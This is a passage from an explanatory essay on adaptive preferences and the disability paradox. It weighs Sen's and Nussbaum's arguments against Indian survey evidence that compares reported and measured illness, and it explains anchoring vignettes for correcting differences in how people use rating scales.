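# Adaptive preferences, hedonic adaptation and the disability paradox: what the evidence shows about contentment in bad conditions

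## What contentment is taken to show, and how adaptation can distort it

People who are poor, ill, disabled or subordinated often say that they are content with their lives. Philosophers and development economists write about adaptive preferences, which are preferences that people form or change because their options are limited. Psychologists study hedonic adaptation, in which a change in feeling or in life satisfaction (a person's overall rating of their life, usually from 0 to 10) fades while the circumstance that caused it persists. Health researchers write about the disability paradox, which is that many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life although outsiders expect a poor one. How far to believe such reports also matters in practice. Health agencies, for instance, need to rate how bad an illness is before they can decide which treatments to fund.

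The philosopher Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes women she talked with in the desert outside Mahabubnagar, then in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this. They knew no other way of living and did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. If asked about their health then, they would probably have said it was good.

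That answer would have been good evidence of what she believed, weaker evidence of how she felt, and very poor evidence of whether she had enough to eat. After the programme the women's discontent rose sharply. They pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, kept flies off their food and washed more often. Nussbaum reports that they were happy with the improvements and would not have gone back, although counting only complaints would have made it look as if the programme had made life worse. Her account of their earlier attitudes seems to rest on their recollections, and she gives no before-and-after measurements, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

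### Three views of well-being

Whether the women were doing well before the programme depends partly on what well-being is. Philosophers use the word for how well a life is going for the person who lives it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), psychologists usually mean something narrower, such as good mood or life satisfaction. Among philosophers, hedonists hold that only experiences ultimately count, with pleasant ones making a life better and unpleasant ones making it worse. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or would want under idealised conditions. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Their lists commonly include knowledge, achievement, close relationships, autonomy and happiness itself.

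Adaptation is a problem for hedonists because they must say that a life has improved once a hardship stops hurting, even if the hardship is still there. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Sen (1985) imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen finds it impossible to believe that this man is doing well just because he is happy. He accepts that happiness is valuable but objects to treating it as the only thing that is.

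Adaptation is a problem for desire-fulfilment theories because desires can change. A person can bring her life closer to her desires by getting more or by wanting less, and the simple form of the theory gives no reason to prefer getting more. Sen adds that downtrodden people often lack the courage to desire what better-placed people confidently desire. A person may therefore not desire something because she lacks hope, even though she might value it highly if she thought about it without fear.

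An objective list avoids both difficulties because, on this view, habituation and smaller goals add nothing to a life beyond any happiness they bring. But its defenders must be willing to overrule people's judgments about their own lives, and the defenders can be wrong. Nussbaum's early lists of central human capabilities included the use of the five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. From about 2000 she worded the item more broadly, as being able to use the senses, to imagine and to think.

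Van der Deijl (2017), in *Which Problem of Adaptation?*, separates two arguments that critics of happiness measures tend to conflate. The axiological argument is that a person who has adapted may feel fine and still not have a good life. The epistemic argument is that once people have adapted, researchers can no longer measure even their happiness or satisfaction well. He thinks the epistemic argument is the more serious threat to measures of subjective well-being. It is also the one that data can help to test. No survey could refute Sen's example of the satisfied poor man, because Sen stipulates that the man really is happy, but researchers can investigate whether real people's ratings match their feelings.

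### The fox and the grapes

The term "adaptive preference" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who modeled it on the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) used the fable against utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks them sour anyway. But he thinks them sour only because he is convinced that he cannot have them, so it is hard to justify the arrangement by pointing to preferences that it produced.

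The philosopher Richard Holton observes in his preface to the book's 2016 edition that the fable is slightly misleading. The fox falsely believes that the grapes are sour. He might instead have stopped wanting grapes, or come to want not to eat them, and then he would have no false belief and his desire would be satisfied. Holton finds two complaints in Elster's objection, which also covers this fox. The first is that if preferences adapted without limit, a rule of satisfying them would give no guidance, because whatever anyone did would satisfy them. The second is that the fox would still have done better if someone had given him the grapes. The strength of the first complaint depends on how completely people adapt, but the second holds even if adaptation is rare.

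In Elster's narrow sense of adaptive preference, a drive makes the fox stop wanting the grapes "behind his back", without any decision on his part. Someone who follows a Stoic or Buddhist discipline deliberately sets out to want only what the world offers, and Holton sees nothing irrational in planning one's own character this way. Many of the people whom development economists worry about fit neither case. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women were paid less than men for heavier work and denied promotion. Jayamma did not protest. At home, she supported the children and did all the housework while her husband spent his earnings on himself, and she did not waste time yearning for another way. Nothing in Nussbaum's account suggests that Jayamma had once wanted equal pay and talked herself out of it. The want seems never to have formed, so a useful definition has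 to cover preferences that limited options shape from the start as well as those they change. Philosophers still dispute which of these preferences deserve suspicion, and psychologists have run experiments to test whether people think less of what they cannot get.

Sen's argument about habituation, developed alongside Elster's work, concerns whole groups more than a single frustrated wish. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he argues that deprived people may be used to inequality, may not know that society could be otherwise, may have lost hope, and may accept the established order as legitimate. Given that outlook, it makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and to limit their desires to what seems feasible, which saves them from disappointment. Their deprivation then hardly shows in measures of happiness or fulfilled desire, though they remain as underfed or overworked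 as before.

The contented person in this argument need not be irrational or insincere, and may be coping as well as anyone could. Sen adds that inequalities often last because the people they disadvantage come to accept them, so a lack of protest is poor evidence that there is no inequality. He accepts, though, that what people desire is some evidence of what they value. The distortion is worst in comparisons between people, when someone treats the fulfilled wishes of a person who dared to wish for little as equal to those of a confident and demanding person. The argument establishes that contentment can hide deprivation but not how often it does, and Sen turned to comparisons of reported and observed health for evidence on that question.

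### From circumstance to answer

When someone says how satisfied she is with her life, her answer comes at the end of a chain:

1. There is a circumstance, such as an illness or a low wage.
2. She recognises it, fully or in part, or fails to.
3. She has feelings about it.
4. She forms goals and preferences in the light of it.
5. She gives an answer.

Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, draw similar distinctions. A person can sense a background noise without noticing it, notice it without judging it, and judge it annoying without ever saying so. They argue that psychologists have modelled adaptation too closely on the senses, as if people got used to unemployment the way they get used to bright light. Judgement, coping strategies and surroundings also play a part, so the same recovery in reported satisfaction can come about in different ways.

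*Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome* (Stolk and van Nooten, 2005) mentions incontinent patients who regain control by using enemas, which takes time and may require a special diet. Suppose one such patient rates her life 8 out of 10, and strangers who hear of her condition guess 5.

Part of the gap may come from the circumstances themselves, because the patient has learnt a routine that works and the strangers pictured the illness without it. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002), in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, asked which kinds of adaptation should make a health service wary of patients' own ratings. According to a commentary by the health economist Brazier (2005), *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, they counted new skills and changed activities among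 the kinds that support using those ratings. Stolk and van Nooten object that the routine takes time and money that a healthy person can spend on something else. They argue that the patient has lost opportunities whether or not the loss makes her unhappy.

Adaptation can also affect what a person recognises. Our patient may no longer notice how much of her day the routine takes up, or may no longer have a clear idea of what full health is like. Menzel and colleagues treat denial and the suppressed recognition of full health as suspect. Errors of recognition are the most likely to do damage, because a person who does not recognise a problem will not look for a remedy. The women near Mahabubnagar began to ask for a health visitor only after they came to see their condition differently.

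Her feelings may have changed too. If the embarrassment and disgust of the early months have really faded, she suffers less, which hedonists and anyone whose objective list includes happiness would count as a gain. Losing a feeling is not a mistake in the way that holding a false belief is. She may no longer be prompted to ask for better treatment, but that is a separate loss. The feelings may also not have faded. Klausen and colleagues distinguish between becoming insensitive to something unpleasant and still feeling it but giving it less weight when judging one's life.

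Suppose a patient has given up long journeys and joined a local choir. Menzel and colleagues count adjusted goals as a reason to trust patients and lowered expectations as a reason to doubt them, but the two can look the same from outside. The offer of a cure might help to tell them apart. Stolk and van Nooten expect that a patient with a real prospect of recovery will see what she could do again and think less of her present state. They conclude that patients' ratings of their own health are invalid and unreliable, which seems too strong. If her rating fell when a cure became possible, that would show that the rating depended on a comparison, but not that her days had been worse than she said. Brazier also notes that people who have adapted to a condition would not necessarily choose it over full health, so she could be content and still want the cure.

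Finally, the answer she gives may be distorted. She may have been comparing herself with other patients, so that her 8 stands for less than a stranger's 8. Researchers call this difference in meaning a scale shift. Her answer may also reflect gratitude, modesty or tiredness of being pitied. She may even be answering a different question. Sen repeats the common observation that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or would answer about her family's welfare. Distortion at this stage misleads the researcher but doesn't change how good or bad her life is.

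The links also affect one another. Klausen and colleagues point out that a person who keeps judging that unemployment has spoiled her life is likely to feel worse as a result, so a change in judgement can change her mood. Even with good data, then, researchers will not always be able to attribute an adaptation to a single link.

### The kinds of data

Single surveys are the cheapest source of evidence. Researchers question a sample of people once, typically about life satisfaction or health, and compare groups, such as people with and without a disability. Each answer reflects both a person's circumstances and how they judge and report them, and a single survey cannot separate these influences. It also cannot show whether a contented group has adapted, since its members may have been more cheerful than others before their circumstances worsened.

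Panel studies deal with that weakness by questioning the same people repeatedly over years. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, for example, tracks the answers of 9,235 participants in Understanding Society, a long-running British survey, who had developed a long-standing illness or disability. If a person's satisfaction drops when an illness begins and recovers while the illness persists, either her feelings or her idea of what an 8 means has adapted, and the ratings alone don't show which.

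Measures of momentary mood capture feelings more directly. Researchers ask people repeatedly through the day how they feel at that moment, so the answers depend little on memory or on a judgment of life as a whole. But researchers cannot tell from a person's hourly mood that she gave up hoping for something ten years ago.

Observed indicators, such as blood pressure readings and death rates, do not rest on the person's own opinion. Sen used a very simple one in 1987, the number of women alive for every 100 men. It was about 106 in Europe and North America, 102 in Africa and 93 in India, and within India it ranged from 87 or 88 in Haryana and Punjab to 103 in Kerala. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women with the African ratio. Sen called this perspective extremely crude, but the ratio bears on how families and governments shared out food and medical care, whatever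 Indian women would have said about their own welfare. It does not measure how the women who survived felt about their lives.

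## Sen's comparisons of reported and observed health

People can report only the illnesses they know they have. They know when they have a headache or feel nauseous. In a 1992 lecture, which Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017) summarise in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, Sen accepted that these feelings are part of being ill and not just symptoms, so the patient's word has to come first. But high blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so someone who has it but has never had it measured can honestly say that she is in good health.

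In a *British Medical Journal* editorial, Sen (2002) distinguished an internal view of health, based on the patient's own perceptions, from an external view, based on the observations of doctors and pathologists. He thought that a good practitioner would want both, but he warned that surveys of self-reported illness can be extremely misleading. As evidence, he compared widows with widowers in Bengal, and Indian states with one another. In both comparisons, the people who reported the least illness seemed to be the worst off. Both rely on survey answers, and later researchers have been able to compare similar answers with medical measurements.

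### Widows and widowers near Calcutta

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, a rural area near Calcutta (Lal and Seal, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, 1949). Sen discussed the survey in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), and the figures usually cited from it are that 48.5% of widowers and 2.5% of widows reported being ill or in "indifferent" health. It is hard to believe that the widows were some twenty times healthier, given that Indian widows have often gone without adequate food, shelter and medical help (Agrawal and Keshri, *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India*, 2014). Sen took the contrast as a sign that the widows had come to regard poor health as normal.

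The two percentages compare men's answers with women's, but neither with a medical examination. "Indifferent health" is not a diagnosis, so a doctor might not have confirmed all of the men's complaints. The widowers may also have been older than the widows. Jensen's *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* reports that about 55% of Indian women aged 60 and over are widows, while about 15% of men that age are widowers, partly because husbands are on average six years older than their wives. If there was a similar age gap in 1944, many women would have lost their husbands young, while widowers would more often have been old, and ill for that reason.

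It also matters who answered for the widows. In India's national health surveys, the head of the household usually answers for everyone in it. Srinivasan and his co-authors analysed the 2014 survey, which covered 333,104 people. The odds of a reported recent ailment, meaning the number of people with one divided by the number without, were 1.68 times as high for people who answered for themselves as for people whose relatives answered for them, after allowing for age, sex, education and other factors. If interviewers in Singur worked in the same way, a son would often have answered for his widowed mother.

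These explanations seem far too small to account for the gap. The 1944 percentages amount to an odds ratio of about 37. In Kerala in 1995–96, according to an analysis by Dilip that Srinivasan and colleagues summarise, people over 60 had about 4.3 times the odds of illness that young adults had. Even if every widower in Singur had been over 60 and answered for himself, and every widow had been young and had a relative answer for her, multiplying the two effects would give an odds ratio of only about 7. This calculation is rough and uses numbers from other decades and places, but it suggests that something else caused most of the gap. Perhaps the widows did not recognise their illnesses, as Sen thought, or recognised them but saw no point, or some danger, in mentioning them.

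The pattern does not appear in more recent data. Agrawal and Keshri used the 2004 round of the national survey, which included 10,111 widows and 3,267 widowers aged 60 or over. Households reported that 337 of every 1,000 widows had been ill in the previous 15 days, compared with 299 of every 1,000 widowers, so the widows' rate was 13% higher. Widows had more diabetes, high blood pressure and joint trouble, while widowers had more cataracts and asthma.

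Agrawal and Keshri did not adjust the 13% difference for age. It may also be smaller than the real difference in illness, since in the research they review women tend to be in worse health than men of the same age, even though they live longer. Widows in 2004 could therefore have left out many illnesses and still have reported more than widowers did. The survey covered the whole country sixty years after the famine, so it cannot show that Sen misread Singur, but its results make it unlikely that Indian widows in general fail to notice that they are ill.

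A better test would be to follow widows who say they are healthy and count how many die. *Widowhood status morbidity and mortality in India* comes fairly close, with data on 82,607 adults from two survey waves seven years apart. Widowed people who had reported an illness died at a higher rate than married people. That gives some reason to take widows' reports of illness seriously, but Sen was worried about widows who are ill and don't report it.

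### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

Sen's comparison of Indian states concerns far more people. In the editorial passage that Srinivasan and colleagues quote, Kerala has the highest literacy and the longest lives of any state, but also the highest rate of reported illness by a very wide margin. States such as Bihar, where lives are short and schools and clinics are poor, have the lowest rates. When Sen compared India and the United States disease by disease, he found that reported rates were even higher in the United States than in Kerala. He had already used the same comparison in *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure*, a lecture he gave for UNICEF in Florence in 1995, which the *Economic Journal* printed in 1998. His explanation was that people with little schooling and little medical care are less aware of which conditions are treatable, and take them for natural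 states of being.

Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar ranking across national surveys. Kerala was at the top in 1973–74, when its rural rate of new illness was almost twice the national average, and again in 2014. The large, poor northern states of Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh were often near the bottom.

But Kerala's people could report more illness because they have more of it. Old people are ill more often, and Kerala has more old people because its people live longer. Medical care can also raise the rate of illness by keeping people with chronic diseases alive for longer. If treatment keeps diabetics alive for 20 years instead of 5, a state that treats them will end up with about four times as many diabetics as a state that doesn't, even if new cases are equally common in both. Everyone in the first state could then be reporting accurately, and its higher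 rate of illness would be a result of better care.

Two of Srinivasan and colleagues' findings make it unlikely that longer lives fully explain Kerala's high rate of reported illness. Kerala ranked first in nearly every breakdown of the data, including by sex and by age group. But the ranking reversed for how long reported illnesses lasted, with the longest average spells in the poor northern states and the shortest in places like Kerala, Tamil Nadu and Punjab. If Kerala's rate were high only because its people live for years with chronic disease, its spells should have been long. The short spells suggest that people in Kerala also reported minor illnesses that people in Bihar did not. However, illnesses also last longer without treatment, which may account for some of the difference in length.

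Reported illness has also risen over time. Between 1995–96 and 2014, the number of people per 1,000 with a reported ailment in the previous 15 days rose from 55 to 89 in the countryside and from 54 to 118 in towns. Over the same period, according to *Emerging trends and patterns of self-reported morbidity in India*, reported cardiovascular disease increased almost sevenfold. The government's statistical office thought people had probably become more conscious of their health and informants better at reporting ailments. Srinivasan and colleagues call this speculation, and point out that the earlier survey ran for a whole year while the later one covered only January to June.

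The definition of illness leaves room for such shifts. Interviewers in the 1950s counted people as ill if they had been in bed for at least 24 hours or could not carry on their normal activities. The 2014 survey defined an ailment as any deviation from a state of physical or mental well-being, and each household had to decide what that state was. People who see a doctor regularly are likely to judge this differently from people who have never seen one. Sen observed in 1992 that regular use of medical services both reduces a person's illness and increases her perception of it.

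### Do less educated people report better health?

Sen's explanation seems to apply to individuals as well as states. If a lack of schooling keeps people from noticing when they are ill, less educated Indians should report less illness than educated Indians, or at least no more. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, tested this with the National Family Health Survey of 1998–99 and the National Sample Survey rounds of 1995–96 and 2004.

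Subramanian and colleagues found, on the contrary, that people with no formal education had higher odds of reporting illness than the most educated people. Their odds were about 1.5 times as high for any illness, about 2.5 times as high for sickness in the last 15 days, and about 1.5 times as high for sickness in the last year. They were also more likely to rate their health as poor. The study concluded that self-reports should be dismissed less readily. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2014 survey. People with more than 12 years of schooling had 0.59 times the odds of a recent ailment that illiterate people had, and among those over 60 they had 0.43 times the odds of calling their health poor.

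The pattern also appears outside India. *Self-reported health assessments in the 2002 World Health Survey*, by Subramanian, Huijts and Avendano, examined how 219,713 adults in 69 countries rated their general health on a five-point scale from "very good" to "very bad". Adults in the least-schooled fifth of their country had 2.3 times the odds of answering "bad" or "very bad" as adults in the most-schooled fifth. More schooling went with better ratings in all 69 countries, though in some the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

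These results rule out the idea that deprivation simply stops people from reporting poor health, but they do not show that deprived people report all of their illnesses. If 40% of uneducated people and 10% of educated people were in poor health, and the uneducated recognised it only half the time, a survey would record 20% against 10%. The less educated would rightly appear to be in worse health, but the gap would be 10 percentage points instead of 30. Subramanian, Huijts and Avendano acknowledge that disadvantaged people may underestimate how ill they are, and advise caution in treating their finding as a validation of self-rated health. In their data, each extra year of schooling made less difference to people's ratings in low-income countries than in high-income ones. That could be because poor people in poor countries miss more of their illnesses, or because schooling does less for health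 there.

The direction of the difference also depends on how researchers define disadvantage and illness. In Dilip's data from Kerala, people in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report an illness than people in the lowest. Among Agrawal and Keshri's older widows, about 36% of those with a high-school education or more reported a non-communicable disease such as diabetes or hypertension, compared with about 21% of illiterate widows. Illiterate widows were more likely to report an infectious disease. Educated widows may really have had more diabetes, or more of them may have been tested for it by a doctor.

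Sen and Subramanian and colleagues could also both be right, Sen about differences between states and Subramanian and colleagues about differences between individuals. If clinics and newspapers in Kerala make everyone there readier to call a condition an illness, both rich and poor people there will report more illness than their counterparts in Bihar. Within each state, the poor will still be sicker than the rich and will still report more illness. A national comparison of educated and uneducated people therefore doesn't test Sen's account of Kerala. Testing it requires comparing reported health with measured health in different states.

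### Asking and measuring the same people

*Socioeconomic Inequalities in Non-Communicable Diseases Prevalence in India* (Vellakkal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) uses a survey of 12,198 adults in six states, carried out for the World Health Organization in 2007. Interviewers asked respondents whether they had ever been diagnosed with each of several diseases, then checked for those diseases. They took three blood pressure readings, used a spirometer to measure how much air people could blow out and how fast, and had them read an eye chart. For angina (chest pain caused by heart disease) and depression, they asked about symptoms and applied standard criteria.

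The check found hypertension in 19.1% of adults, twice the 9.4% who reported a diagnosis. The gap was much larger among the poor, as the following percentages for the poorest and richest fifths of households show.

| Condition | Diagnosis reported, poorest fifth | Diagnosis reported, richest fifth | Found by the check, poorest fifth | Found by the check, richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 5.3 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 21.3 |
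| Angina | 3.0 | 2.7 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| Depression | 2.4 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Vision problems | 5.1 | 6.6 | 19.5 | 12.4 |
| Asthma and lung disease | 7.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The rich reported a diagnosis of hypertension almost three times as often as the poor, but blood pressure readings showed that it was nearly as common among the poor. A health ministry that relied on diagnoses would wrongly conclude that hypertension was mainly a problem of the rich. The figures for vision are harder to interpret because people were asked about a diagnosis of cataract, while the eye chart detects poor sight of any kind, and people who owned glasses wore them for the test.

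The angina figures are the most interesting for Sen's argument because the check for angina relied on people's own answers. Interviewers asked people whether they had chest pain when they walked uphill or hurried, whether it went away when they stopped, and where in the chest it was. More than three times as many poor people as rich people gave answers that suggest angina. These poor people had noticed the pain and reported it when asked, but most had no diagnosis. When researchers in Bangladesh compared the questionnaire with cardiologists' diagnoses, it missed about half of the true cases and wrongly picked out 11% of the people without the disease, but such errors seem unlikely to explain so large a gap between rich and poor.

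Sen suggested that people in Bihar might have a very low "perception of illness", which can mean two things. Someone may not notice that anything is wrong, or she may notice that her chest hurts but not know that she has a known, treatable disease. The angina and depression figures point mostly to the second. Both keep people from getting help, but they call for different remedies, and only the first would make someone content with her health.

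Women in this survey did not underreport hypertension relative to men. Measured rates were almost the same, at 19.5% for women and 19.3% for men, but 12.4% of women reported a diagnosis, compared with 7.0% of men. Perhaps women meet health workers more often, for instance during pregnancy. The contrast between the sexes in Singur does not carry over to hypertension in 2007.

Access to doctors also seems to explain why the results vary between countries. *Are estimates of socioeconomic inequalities in chronic disease artefactually narrowed* uses data on 42,464 people from the same international survey programme. It reports that in China, Ghana and India the rich had more diagnosed hypertension, angina, poor vision and depression than the poor. The difference shrank or reversed when the study used measurements or symptom questions instead of diagnoses. There was no such consistent change in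 Mexico, Russia and South Africa, which the study classes as upper-middle-income.

Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared individuals' reports of high blood pressure with their readings. They used a 2010 pilot survey of older people in Punjab, Rajasthan, Kerala and Karnataka and analysed 1,149 respondents aged 45 to 85. Seventeen per cent said that a health professional had told them they had high blood pressure, but 43% had it according to the readings. Of the people with high readings, 77% had not reported the condition. Under a stricter definition of hypertension, the measured rate fell to 17%, the same as the reported rate. This match was a coincidence, since 76% of those with high readings still had not reported the condition.

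The survey's figures for single states are probably the most direct check on Sen's comparison that a survey of this size could provide. In Kerala, 33% of people reported high blood pressure and 33% had high readings. In Rajasthan, which is one of the poor northern states, like Bihar, 3% reported it and 47% had high readings. Hypertension therefore appeared far more common in Kerala from people's answers, but was more common in Rajasthan when measured. Among people with high readings, 57% in Kerala and 94% in Rajasthan had not reported the condition.

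Blood pressure readings can also mislead. In Kerala, 28% of people with normal readings said they had hypertension, compared with 1% in Rajasthan. Many of them were probably taking medicine that worked, so their answers were right and the readings missed their hypertension. Counting everyone with either a high reading or a reported diagnosis gives about 52% in Kerala and 48% in Rajasthan, so hypertension may have been about equally common in the two states. These figures are imprecise because the samples were only a few hundred people from two districts in each state, but the elevenfold difference in reported hypertension is far too large to be explained by sampling. Sen's account of Kerala fits the evidence on this disease well.

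People fail to report diseases for reasons other than poverty. Onur and Velamuri note that Johnston and colleagues found a gap of similar size between reported and measured hypertension in England. In Ontario, Baker and colleagues matched survey answers to health records for 13 conditions, and for each condition, more than half of the people who had it on record had not reported it. In their Indian sample, Onur and Velamuri found that literate people were somewhat less likely to miss their hypertension, by about 7 percentage points, but that neither years of schooling nor household spending made a clear difference. Well-off people also fail to notice diseases without symptoms, and this can happen without any adaptation.

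Lung disease is a less reliable example. Only 4% of Onur and Velamuri's respondents reported it, while 43% tested positive, but the researchers had valid tests for only 577 people and advise caution. Vellakkal and colleagues found slightly fewer cases by spirometer than by diagnosis. Their test was stricter, requiring poor lung function compared with similar people as well as signs of obstruction, and this probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

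### Why general ratings do better than lists of diseases

Onur and Velamuri's survey asked whether a health professional had ever told the respondent that she had hypertension. Someone who has never seen a health professional must answer no, however high her blood pressure, so her truthful answer depends on her contact with doctors as well as on her health. She can rate her general health without a doctor, going by how easily she gets tired, whether she sleeps, what hurts and whether she can still do her work. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* makes this point in defence of general ratings, which can take in all of a person's ailments at once, including the early symptoms of undiagnosed diseases.

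Death rates provide a check on general health ratings that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Idler and Benyamini's 1997 review found that in the great majority of studies, people's ratings of their own health improved predictions of who would die. Most of this work comes from rich countries, but Subramanian, Huijts and Avendano mention studies from Bangladesh and Indonesia with similar results. Less educated people rate their health as worse partly because they are ill more often, and much of that illness is the kind that people feel.

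General ratings are still imprecise. Cramm and colleagues, using the same pilot survey as Onur and Velamuri, compared older Indians' ratings of their health and their ability to manage daily activities with tests of lung function and grip strength. The correlation was 0.14 at most, and people tended to overstate their health. Some of this mismatch is to be expected, since a general rating also reflects pain and low mood, which a grip test doesn't measure. But a woman with dangerously high blood pressure and no symptoms will rate her health as good, so her rating will reveal the problem no better than the question about diagnosis does.

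Sen's claim has held up best for diagnosed disease. Where people have little schooling and few doctors, counts of reported disease miss more cases and can reverse the true order of two states, or of rich and poor. The stronger reading of his claim, that deprived people do not perceive themselves as ill and so report good health, does not fit most of the evidence. Poor and uneducated Indians report more sickness and worse health than their better-off neighbours, and tell interviewers about chest pain and despair that no doctor has recorded. The Singur widows remain the most striking case for the stronger reading, but that case rests on two percentages from one place in an exceptional year.

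General health ratings are a poor way to compare countries, and missing diagnoses cannot be the reason, because people can answer the question without a diagnosis. Across all the countries in the World Health Survey, the share of adults who rated their health as bad or very bad had no significant correlation with life expectancy, although the share was, as expected, much higher in Swaziland (48.9%) than in Australia, Uruguay and the United Arab Emirates (2.5%). People in different countries may simply mean different things by "bad". Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, found a similar difference within India, where adults from different states put different values on identical descriptions of ill health.

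## Different standards behind the same answer

Two people can mean different things by "good health" even when both are sincere and aware of all their symptoms. Such a scale shift might explain why patients rate their lives so highly, or why people in Kerala report worse health than people in Bihar, without anyone being mistaken about themselves. The patients and the people in Bihar would have a lower standard for "good". But a critic could use the same explanation to dismiss any contentment that surprises her. To find out how much scale shifts explain, researchers need to separate people's standards from the lives they are judging.

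### Cut-points

Researchers usually start from a simple model in which each person has a true level of health or well-being on a continuous scale, which no survey observes directly. Each person also has cut-points, the levels at which her answer changes from one word to the next. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, illustrate this with age. If an interviewer could ask people only whether they were young adults, middle-aged or elderly, people in a country where lives are short might call anyone over 40 elderly, and the interviewer could easily mistake the younger of two countries for the older.

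Suppose two women's health can be scored from 0 to 100, but a survey lets them describe it only as "bad", "fair" or "good". A's health is 35, and she calls health "fair" from 20 and "good" from 30. B's health is 60, but she calls health "fair" only from 40 and "good" only from 70. So A answers "good" and B answers "fair", and the survey wrongly ranks A as healthier.

An anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person that all respondents rate, can correct for these different standards. Suppose the woman in the vignette has a health of 38. A rates the woman's health as "good", the same as A's own, while B rates it as "bad", below B's own. This places B above the woman and A level with her, which restores the true order.

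A vignette separates the two women only if it describes the right level of health. At 50, both would have rated it the same as their own health, and at 25 both would have rated it worse. A single vignette can also produce the wrong ranking. If A's health were 90, she would still rate both herself and the vignette "good", and the researcher would wrongly rank her below B. Finer answer categories and more vignettes reduce this risk. King and colleagues typically used five to seven vignettes, and advise placing them where people's standards differ.

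When people answer with numbers, a simple formula can correct for their different standards. Let y be a person's rating of herself, and z₁ and z₂ her ratings of vignettes about a worse-off and a better-off imaginary person. If people's use of the scale differs only in how much they stretch it or shift it up or down, her corrected level is (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁). Someone who rates herself 7 and the two vignettes 4 and 10 gets 0.5. Someone who rates herself 5 and the vignettes 2 and 6 gets 0.75, so her 5 represents a better state than the other person's 7.

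King and colleagues built a statistical model with two linked parts for answers given in words. Each vignette describes the same state to everyone, so in the first part any systematic difference in how groups rate it is treated as a difference in cut-points. The second part applies those cut-points to people's ratings of themselves, and any remaining gap between the groups is treated as real.

### What the corrections changed

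King and colleagues used the method to study political influence. In 2002, interviewers asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican provinces how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Although Mexicans had recently voted the ruling party out of office, and nothing similar had happened in China, the Chinese respondents reported having more say. The vignettes described people who lacked clean drinking water. They ranged from Alison, whose candidate was about to win an election on the issue, to Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's.

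After adjusting for age, sex and education, the Chinese respondents' uncorrected answers were 0.67 of a standard deviation above the Mexicans'. After correction with the vignettes, they were 0.36 below. This shift of about one standard deviation arose mostly because the Chinese respondents needed far less influence before they would call it "a little say". The provinces were not a representative sample of either country, and the only check on the result is what King and colleagues already knew about Chinese and Mexican politics.

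Eyesight allows a better check. Surveys of 9,484 adults in China and 1,183 in Slovakia asked how much difficulty people had recognising someone across a road, and a random half also took an eye chart test. On average, Chinese respondents saw from 6 metres what someone with normal sight sees from 10.8 metres. Slovaks had better sight, with a figure of 8.0 metres. The uncorrected answers showed no difference between the countries, while the corrected ones put Chinese respondents 0.46 of a standard deviation worse. The correction moved the answers in the right direction, but the chart and the ratings use different units, so the comparison can't confirm that the correction was the right size.

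Standards also seem to differ between age groups. Salomon, Tandon and Murray (2004), in *Comparability of self rated health*, analysed a pilot survey in which 406 people in China, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates rated vignettes about mobility. On a vignette shared by three of the countries, the oldest respondents rated the same difficulty in moving around more leniently than the youngest did. If old people are as lenient about themselves, their own ratings understate how much mobility declines with age. People in Sri Lanka rated the same descriptions more harshly than people in China did. Salomon and colleagues did not correct anyone's own ratings, so their results show the direction of these differences but not how much a correction would change the ratings.

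Sen's concern was partly about rich and poor people in the same country. Bago d'Uva, van Doorslaer and colleagues (2008) examined this in *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?*, with 7,770 people in Indonesia, 5,129 in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh and 7,156 in three Chinese provinces. Respondents disagreed about the vignettes. One described a person who gets chest pain and becomes breathless after walking up to 200 metres but can do so without help. In Indonesia, about 36% called this a severe problem with moving around, 35% a moderate one, 19% a mild one and 7% no problem.

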